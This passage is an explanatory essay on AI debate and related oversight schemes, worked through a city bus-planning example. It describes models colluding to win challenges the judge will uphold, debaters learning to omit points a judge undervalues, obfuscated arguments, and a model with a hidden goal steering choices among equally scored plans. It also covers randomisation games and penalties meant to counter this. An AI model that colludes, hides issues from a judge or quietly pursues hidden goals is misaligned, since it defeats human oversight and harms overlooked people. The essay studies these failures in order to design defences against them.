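This is positive when

s > c / (b + c)

Suppose a debater gains b if its challenge to the question succeeds and loses c if it fails. If b and c are both 1, a challenge is worth making when its chance of success is above 50%. If b is 3 and c is 1, the threshold is 25%. If the challenge also uses up a turn that would have been worth t in the main debate, the threshold rises to (c + t) / (b + c), which is 60% when b and c are both 1 and t is 0.2.

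Suppose the city holds 100 debates, and one debater in each could raise a challenge. Ten of these challenges have an 80% chance of success, 20 have a 30% chance and 70 have a 10% chance.

| b | c | Threshold | Challenges made | Upheld | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 30 | 14 | 16 |
| 19 | 1 | 5% | 100 | 21 | 79 |

At the lowest threshold, the judge must hear a challenge in every debate, and many of the extra successes will be the judge's mistakes. The highest threshold removes the 20 doubtful challenges, which may include the ones that matter most. The organiser could shorten each challenge by allowing a single objection and no further exchange. Elasky and colleagues used a similar format as a baseline for ordinary answers. They showed the judge only the first answer and the critic's opening stance, to isolate the value of the critic's first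 check. But their critics were checking code and puzzles, where one specific error can prove an answer wrong.

A fixed reward also doesn't depend on how much harm a challenge could prevent. A challenge with a 30% chance of saving passengers 25 points of harm is worth 7.5 points on average, and one with an 80% chance of saving them 1 point is worth 0.8. With b = c = 1, a debater would raise only the second. If b instead equals the harm avoided and c is fixed at 5, the debater needs a chance of success above one sixth for the first challenge and five sixths for the second, so it would raise only the first. Irving and his co-authors similarly suggest replacing a win or loss with a graded score, and note that this requires more information from the judge. Here the judge would have to estimate the harm. A judge who gave night travellers a twentieth of their proper weight would think that the daytime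 plan did more harm than cutting route B, and would reject the challenge whatever the reward.

More generally, s is the chance that the judge will agree with a challenge, which may be quite different from the chance that the challenge is right. Debaters who train against a judge that undervalues night travel will learn not to mention night travel.

If the organiser adds the reward b from outside, the debate is no longer zero-sum, and copies of one model can gain together by agreeing on challenges that the judge will uphold. Irving and his co-authors had a related worry that rewarding both debaters for seeming honest would invite collusion. The danger is greater if the same model also writes the questions, because it would then gain most by writing questions with obvious flaws.

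Taking b from the opponent removes this gain, but it also leaves the model with no incentive to write good questions, because one copy gains exactly what the other loses. The organiser could instead penalise the copy that wrote the question whenever a challenge succeeded. This would give the model an incentive to write better questions, but an equally strong one to write questions whose flaws other copies don't notice. The bus model already writes such questions unintentionally.

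### The case for asking a broader question

All of these rules may be unnecessary. The city could ask "What should the city do?" and let both debaters answer freely. If Alice says the city should cut route B, Bob can propose running the daytime route less often, and he wins if the judge prefers it. Alice can expect this, so she has to open with the best plan she knows. An omission harms the decision only if it makes her plan worse than some other plan, and Bob can then propose that plan.

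This objection is strong because it turns the problem that debate can't address into the one debate was designed for. Nobody has to reward challenges or decide what counts as a fair question. The broad question also works well with many plans, because two opening answers are enough if the judge can compare any pair, as in the holiday example. A knockout tournament among 40 plans would take six rounds.

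Training should also help. Assigned-side debate doesn't reward a debater for thinking of the daytime plan. With free answers, the first copy to think of it wins, so training makes later copies more likely to look for similar plans.

A commenter on the post *Unexploitable search* used the same argument to claim that research advice which names an overlooked problem should beat advice that doesn't. On this view, an AI that kept quiet about the problem would be performing below its ability, which training could correct. But the judge has to recognise problems well enough that pointing out real ones earns the AI more reward than inventing them, even after training has taught it to avoid anything that looks suspicious.

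For a small decision with a well-informed judge, this argument seems right, and the city should ask the broad question. The argument weakens as the decision grows. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* uses a long report on public policy as an example of work that people struggle to give good feedback on. Comparing two complete plans for a city's transport would be about as hard.

Free answers also make the judge's mistakes more harmful. Suppose the city has 40 possible plans. The daytime plan is worth 95 points and the other 39 are worth 70 each. The judge's estimate of each plan's worth has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the judge compares the daytime plan with one of the others at random, it prefers the daytime plan 88% of the time. But a debater that can predict the judge's estimates will pick whichever of the 39 the judge overrates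 most, and the daytime plan then wins only about a third of the time.

This calculation leaves out rebuttals, which are the point of having a debate. If they reduced the judge's error to 5 points, the daytime plan would win more than 99% of the time. So the broad question works if the debaters can correct most of the judge's misunderstandings, which may take a long exchange on a large plan. Geoffrey Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial exchange, whereas people can trade dozens or hundreds of points. He expects superintelligent models to do better. Until then, an organiser with a large decision will probably have to split it into smaller questions, which someone will have to choose.

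Free answers reward Bob for naming the missing plan, but he also has to think of it, and a copy of Alice may overlook the same thing. If he only suspects that she has missed something, he will probably lose. In the same interview, Irving described experiments in which people debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. One winning strategy was an obfuscated argument, with a flaw that neither side could locate. If the honest debater said that something was wrong, the other could answer that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point it out. Irving said that researchers still lack a good solution. A debater who told the judge that a plan forgets somebody, but couldn't say whom, would get much the same reply.

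One of the post's defenders raised the same difficulty in the comments. A model may easily find a harmful solution when nobody can easily find an explanation that people would recognise. The defender also described harm that builds up over many steps, none of which looks bad alone. Suppose the city asks every month how to save a little more money. Each time, the best answer is to remove one late departure from the hospital, because another bus leaves soon afterwards. After a year there may be no late buses left, even though every debate was open to any plan and the judge chose correctly each time. To reveal this harm, the question would have to cover the whole year as well as every type of plan.

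### Debating which question to debate

Someone has to decide how broad a question should be, and even a broad question reflects that choice. "How should the city save this money?" assumes that the city should save it. "What should the city do?" drops that assumption, but it also allows answers about flood defences and schools, so a judge who wants the most useful answer may no longer hear about buses.

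The organiser could also let the debaters settle which question is right, but that debate would need its own question, options and standard for "right". A debater could challenge any of these, which would require another debate whose question could also be challenged, with no natural place to stop.

In practice, the organiser can stop when another level would recover less than its judging time is worth. Suppose each level recovers half of the remaining selection loss and uses judging time worth 2 points. If the loss starts at 25 points, the first four levels recover 12.5, 6.25, about 3.1 and about 1.6 points. The city should hold three levels and accept the remaining loss of about 3 points. The regress is harmless if levels recover loss at this rate, because most of the benefit comes early.

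The assumption fails if the same mistake affects every level. A model that leaves out the daytime plan because it undervalues night travel may also defend the question that left it out, and then defend the standard that made that question look reasonable. No level would recover the plan, and the debaters' agreement might make the city more confident in the original question. Irving and his co-authors suggest checking whether a debate is converging by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. The city could do the same after each level, but the judge's opinion might stop changing only because the debaters had stopped raising new points.

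A person could instead end the regress by writing one standing question for all the city's debates, such as "Does another plan save the same money with less harm to residents?" The wording would still contain assumptions, including that the savings target is right. But officials and the public could examine one question far more carefully than they could examine thousands of separate ones. The standing question would also give every debater a reason to look beyond the shortlist. The answer would still depend on which plans the debaters could think of, unless the city also got plans from people or from a different model.

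## Taking the choice of questions away from the model

New debate rules help only if a debater thinks of what is missing. The city could instead stop the model from choosing the questions on its own. It could write the questions itself, collect them from several sources, choose some at random, or allow debates only on the kinds of questions where debate seems reliable.

### Questions written by people

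Officials could write the questions before the model drafts anything. The low weight the model gives to night travellers would then not affect which questions are asked, though it could still affect the answers. But people also leave things out, including things they care about.

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in an important decision. The students then picked the relevant objectives from a master list of about 30 and matched their own entries to it, which showed how many relevant objectives they had recognised but not thought of.

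| Decision | Students | Relevant objectives | Thought of unaided | Recognised only on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing a business school (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In all three studies, the students missed slightly more than half of their own objectives. Those in the internship study were making the decision at the time and had a week to think about it, with a reminder partway through.

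Many of the missed objectives were important. The executive students ranked their top ten objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. About 35% had missed the objective they ranked first, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. In the internship study, students rated the missed objectives 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed.

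The students gave only 2.9 out of 9 to an objective that the researchers had added as a check and that no student had mentioned, so they weren't calling everything important, though some may have ticked anything that sounded sensible. Bond and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence that missing objectives lead to worse decisions.

They also describe a real case in which one of them interviewed 12 executives at Seagate Software for about an hour each about what the company should aim for, then sent each a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 objectives, and the average executive had named 36% of them. Only one executive named an objective for society, although society was among the topics the interviewer was ready to raise. Officials who travel by day could overlook night travellers in the same way.

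Prompting helps if it is demanding enough. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, had 295 students list their objectives for an internship. The students listed 6.4 on average, and each then received one of six prompts to add more.

| Prompt | Objectives added on average |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.55 |
| A warning that people usually miss more than half, then "add any" | 2.77 |
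| The warning, then "add at least three" | 3.08 |
| The warning, then "add at least six" | 3.90 |
| The warning, then "add at least nine" | 4.87 |
| The warning, then four categories to consider | 3.56 |

The students rated the added objectives about as important as their original ones. An official who asks colleagues for nine more questions might therefore get several good ones, but should expect little from asking whether they have forgotten anything.

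Examples can make people overlook more. In another experiment, Bond and colleagues gave some students four sample objectives to start them off. These students later recognised an average of 10.8 relevant objectives that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students given no examples. A model's list of questions could have the same effect on officials, so they should write their own list before reading the model's.

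The researchers also reanalysed their 2008 data and found that omissions clustered by subject. In the first study, students named 2.60 objectives in the category they covered best and 0.58 in the one they covered worst. An even spread would have given 1.84 and 1.36. An official who forgets one question about night travel may therefore forget most of the other questions on that subject.

Writing questions also takes time. The Seagate interviews alone took about 12 hours. A city can spend that long on one plan, but not on every small choice a model makes while drafting it. Bowkis and colleagues warn that people are more likely to overlook mistakes when they have to review large volumes of AI research quickly, and officials who had to approve thousands of questions would face the same pressure. They could keep control of the few questions that shape the rest, such as which hours the passenger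 survey covers and whether any route has to be cut.

### Questions from several sources

The city could also collect questions from several sources, in the hope that they have different blind spots. Suppose each source misses an issue with probability m. In a share c of cases, all the sources succeed or fail together, and in the rest they do so independently. The chance that all n sources miss the issue is

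P(all miss) = c · m + (1 − c) · mⁿ

If each source misses the issue 30% of the time, the results are as follows.

| Number of sources | Always independent | Together in half of cases | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 16% | 30% |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | 15% | 30% |

In the middle column, no number of sources can bring the figure below 15%. Adding one source that is independent of the first three would reduce it from 16% to about 5%, even if that source also misses the issue 30% of the time. One independent source can therefore lower the figure more than seven similar ones.

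The Seagate case gives some idea of how well pooling works in practice. Bond and colleagues published a table of which executive named which objective. Calculations from that table show that three executives chosen at random would together have named about 72% of the 39 objectives on average, and six would have named about 90%. If each executive had independently named each objective with a probability of 36%, the figures would have been 74% and 93%, so their omissions overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict.

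That is encouraging, but the average doesn't show how likely a group is to miss a rare objective. A random group of three executives had only a one in four chance of including the one who mentioned society. The list of 39 also leaves out any objective that all 12 executives missed.

How much a city gains from pooling depends on which sources it chooses.

- Affected people are probably the most independent source, because they know about the buses from using them. A hospital cleaner knows when the last bus leaves because she has missed it. But the city first has to think of inviting her, and a consultation held on a weekday afternoon may take place while she is asleep.
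- Models from other developers are cheap to consult, but they often make similar mistakes. They are more useful as an addition to people than as a replacement for them.
- Outside reviewers, such as a passenger group or planners from another city, may bring different experience. Their independence also depends on what they read. If everyone starts from the same survey of travel between seven and seven, they may all miss the same passengers.

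Bowkis and colleagues point out that human reviewers also share biases, which can make their errors correlated. They suggest using a Bayesian belief network, a technique from safety engineering that maps how the probabilities of different claims depend on each other. The city could make a rough version by recording which data each source used.

In their 2010 paper, Bond and colleagues advise public agencies to have each stakeholder first write a list alone, because discussion can draw people away from their own ideas. The agency should then combine the lists and show each stakeholder what happened to their entries. This last step would be a useful check if the city had the model combine the lists. A model that undervalues night travel might merge "How will cleaners get home at two in the morning?" into a general question about service quality, and the cleaners could then object.

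Pooling also produces more questions than the judge has time for. If the model ranks the combined list, night travel may end up at the bottom again. The city could prevent this by giving each source a fixed number of debates, though some sources might use theirs on minor complaints.

### Questions chosen at random

Random selection can bring up a neglected question without anyone recognising that it is neglected. In the earlier example with 40 candidate questions and time for ten debates, a fully random draw spent many debates on unimportant questions. The city could instead let the model choose seven and draw three at random from the remaining 33, which include all eight night questions. The chance of debating at least one night question would be

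1 − C(25, 3) / C(33, 3) ≈ 0.58

The model alone would have chosen none. The ten questions would have about 291 points of harm at stake on average, compared with 305 for the model's own ten, so filling some places at random lowers the harm at stake by only about 14 points. But the draw can only pick questions that somebody has already written down.

Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed a more elaborate use of randomness in *Unexploitable search*. Their method addresses what they call the exploitable search problem, described earlier, in which a model pursues some other goal through its choice among acceptable answers. Ordinary training doesn't correct this because the model's score doesn't fall.

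Suppose the city scores plans by the money they save and the passenger journeys they keep, and many plans tie. An AI with the goal of ending night services could always pick the tied plan that hurt those services most. Each plan would look fine on its own, but the night network would shrink every year.

One possible remedy is to reward the model for varying its answers. If this worked perfectly, the model would choose each answer in proportion to its score, so a hidden preference could not affect the choice. Pfau and Irving expect this ideal to be too hard to reach in most cases. A model that falls short of it can vary its answers in ways that don't matter, for instance by renaming variables in a computer program.

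### The proposed game

Their alternative is a zero-sum game between two players.

1. Bob chooses a rule that labels some answers "evil" and keeps it hidden from Alice.
2. Alice gives an answer.
3. If the rule accepts her answer, she wins.
4. If the rule labels it evil, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer with a similar score that the rule accepts.

Bob doesn't need to know which answers are harmful. Suppose four bus plans tie for the highest score and both players have unlimited computing power. Bob's best strategy is to accept one of the four at random and reject the other three. Alice then wins a quarter of the time whichever plan she picks. If she favoured one plan, Bob could reject it more often, so her best strategy is to pick each plan equally often. This removes any systematic preference among the tied plans, whatever the reason.

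A random choice among the tied plans is still likely to be bad if most of them are bad. Pfau and Irving therefore assume that near every bad output there is a good one with a similar score. This would be true if every bad output were a good one with a removable flaw. For example, a plan that drops the last bus from the hospital might have a counterpart that drops a nearly empty midday bus instead. They argue that under this assumption, at least half of Alice's answers will be good.

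The one-half figure holds only if each bad plan has its own good counterpart. If nine bad plans were all close to the same good one, a random choice among the ten would be good only 10% of the time.

Pfau and Irving call one half a weak goal and a starting point. It would be a poor guarantee for a single decision about the buses, but it is more useful against harm that builds up over many decisions. If each choice is independently bad at most half the time, the chance that ten in a row hurt night travellers is at most about one in 1,000.

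For real models, Pfau and Irving suggest Bob's rules could be short prompts. The rule would label an answer evil if adding the prompt made that answer less likely. Suppose Bob's prompt is "Everyone on the late shift must be able to get home." A plan to cut route B would probably become less likely, and Bob would win if he could write a plan with a similar score that fitted the prompt. Short prompts would let the game ignore trivial differences between answers, which might make training much faster. But Bob has to think of a prompt about late shifts, which a copy of the bus model may not do. Pfau and Irving also warn that if Alice and Bob share a bad goal, they might collude by avoiding prompts that would expose it.

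### Objections to the game

A commenter on the post argued that the game could make a good model worse. If Bob has rules that detect harm, he can also use their opposites, which label harmless answers evil. He would have a reason to, because otherwise Alice could win by always being harmless. She might then do harm about half the time even if she would have done none without the game. The commenter also saw no way to reduce that rate to almost zero.

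The reply was that most of Bob's rules would have nothing to do with safety, such as a rule requiring an answer to draw on a particular paper. Harmful goals would also be hard to pursue together without visibly lowering the score. The reply listed three separate aims: keeping answers varied, preventing them from repeatedly serving one hidden goal, and making harmful answers rare. According to the reply, the first two might not be too hard, but the third probably wouldn't work for problems such as hidden weaknesses in code.

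Given this exchange, the game might stop a model from harming the same people every time, but it can't be relied on to make a particular plan good.

The same commenter preferred to keep the model close to what people would write. At any point partway through the model's output, a person would take over and continue as effectively and safely as they could. Developers would train a second model to imitate these continuations, then penalise the first model for departing from them. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

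KL = Σ p(y) · ln(p(y) / h(y))

Here p(y) is the probability that the model writes y, h(y) is the probability that the imitator writes it, and the sum covers everything the model might write.

This penalty discourages strange additions much more than omissions. Suppose half of the plans that people write consider night travel. A model that never considers it, but otherwise writes as people do, receives a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.7. A model that always adds a question people ask in only one of 1,000 plans receives a penalty of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The method should therefore help against an AI that plants something odd in its plans. It would help less against one that leaves out night travellers, and hardly at all if the people it imitates seldom think of them.

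A reply in the discussion pointed out that the method limits the model to roughly human ability and needs a continuing supply of human work. These limits may not matter much for a bus plan, but they matter for AI systems that do research beyond human ability.

These ideas remain largely untested. In *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of a research agenda, AISI asks for a simple benchmark that reveals exploitable search and for a way to test solutions by having one team attack them. AISI knew of no earlier work on either. One test proposed in the discussion of the post was to train a model to write insecure code, apply the game, and see whether the rate of insecure code returned to normal.

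### Randomness against an honest mistake

Pfau and Irving designed the game for a model that steers its answers on purpose. It could also help against an honest value error, because it discourages any predictable preference among answers with similar scores. If the city's score ignored night travel, plans that protected it would tie with plans that didn't, and the bus model could no longer pick the unprotective plans every time.

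The game can't help if the score contains the same error as the model. In the earlier figures, the bus model valued cutting route B at 98.5 points, cutting route A at 97 and running the daytime route less often at 95. If the city used those values as its score and treated plans within two points of the best as similar, only the two night cuts would qualify, and the game would randomise between two bad plans.

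With a margin of four points, all three plans would qualify. But picking one at random would be worth 68 points to the city on average, slightly less than the 70 it would get by cutting route B. The daytime plan and the worst plan would each have a one-in-three chance of being picked.

Random selection works better when it is used only to draw up a shortlist, and the final choice is made through debate. Suppose the city draws two of the three plans at random and the judge always picks the better one. Two of the three pairs include the daytime plan, so the average value rises to about 87 points. The benefit shrinks as the number of plans grows, since a random pair from 40 plans would include any particular plan only one time in 20.

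### Debate only on some kinds of question

The city could also limit debate to questions where it has good reason to trust the verdict. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, a forum post, suggests that debate is safe for some questions, unsafe for others, and of unknown safety for the rest. It recommends finding the largest class of questions for which there are strong reasons, ideally a proof, to believe debate is safe, and allowing debate only on those.

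According to the discussion below the post, mathematical proofs are probably safe because people can judge them well, while questions that are vague or play on people's biases are very likely unsafe. Asking for a reasonable way to cure cancer might fall in between. One of the discussion's examples of an unsafe question is where to go on holiday, which Irving and his co-authors also used to introduce debate in 2018.

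Under this restriction, the city could hold debates about the bus plan's fuel costs and timetables, but not about how much stranded passengers matter. This would stop the city from treating a debate verdict as an answer to a question the judge couldn't settle. But the city would still have to decide how much stranded passengers matter, without the help of debate.

Someone also has to decide which questions are in scope. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues excludes value judgements, and it has developers log and monitor conversations with the AI partly to keep questions within scope. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that future protocols could let debaters block questions on which they think people are likely to be biased. This might prevent some bad verdicts, but it would give the model some control over the choice of questions again. The bus model might block a question about stranded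 cleaners because it predicted that sympathy would make the judge overestimate the harm.

A value error can also make a value question look like a technical one. Suppose the choice is between cutting route B and running the daytime route less often. Under the bus model's weights, cutting route B does 1.5 points of harm and reducing the daytime service does 5, so cutting route B is clearly better. If night travellers get full weight, cutting route B does 30 points of harm and is clearly worse. A rule that refers only close calls to people would not refer this decision under either set of weights.

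It would be safer to try every weight for night travellers from 0 to 1 and refer the question to people if the answer changes. Here the answer changes at a weight of one sixth, so the question would be referred. The model could do this calculation without having the right weight. But someone has to decide which groups' weights to vary, and a model that leaves out night travellers might not vary theirs. Officials could list the groups in advance after consulting the people who use the buses.

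Even if the questions are sorted perfectly, someone still has to choose which of the permitted ones to debate. "Which of routes A and B costs less to run?" has a factual answer that a debate might establish reliably, but that answer doesn't tell the city whether to cut either route. If the city debates only questions like this, officials will have cost figures that were carefully checked but no similarly checked information about how people will get home, so they may give the costs too much weight.

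The city council would probably decide the excluded questions, and residents can vote the council out. At an AI company, the developers would probably decide them, and few of the people affected would have any say.
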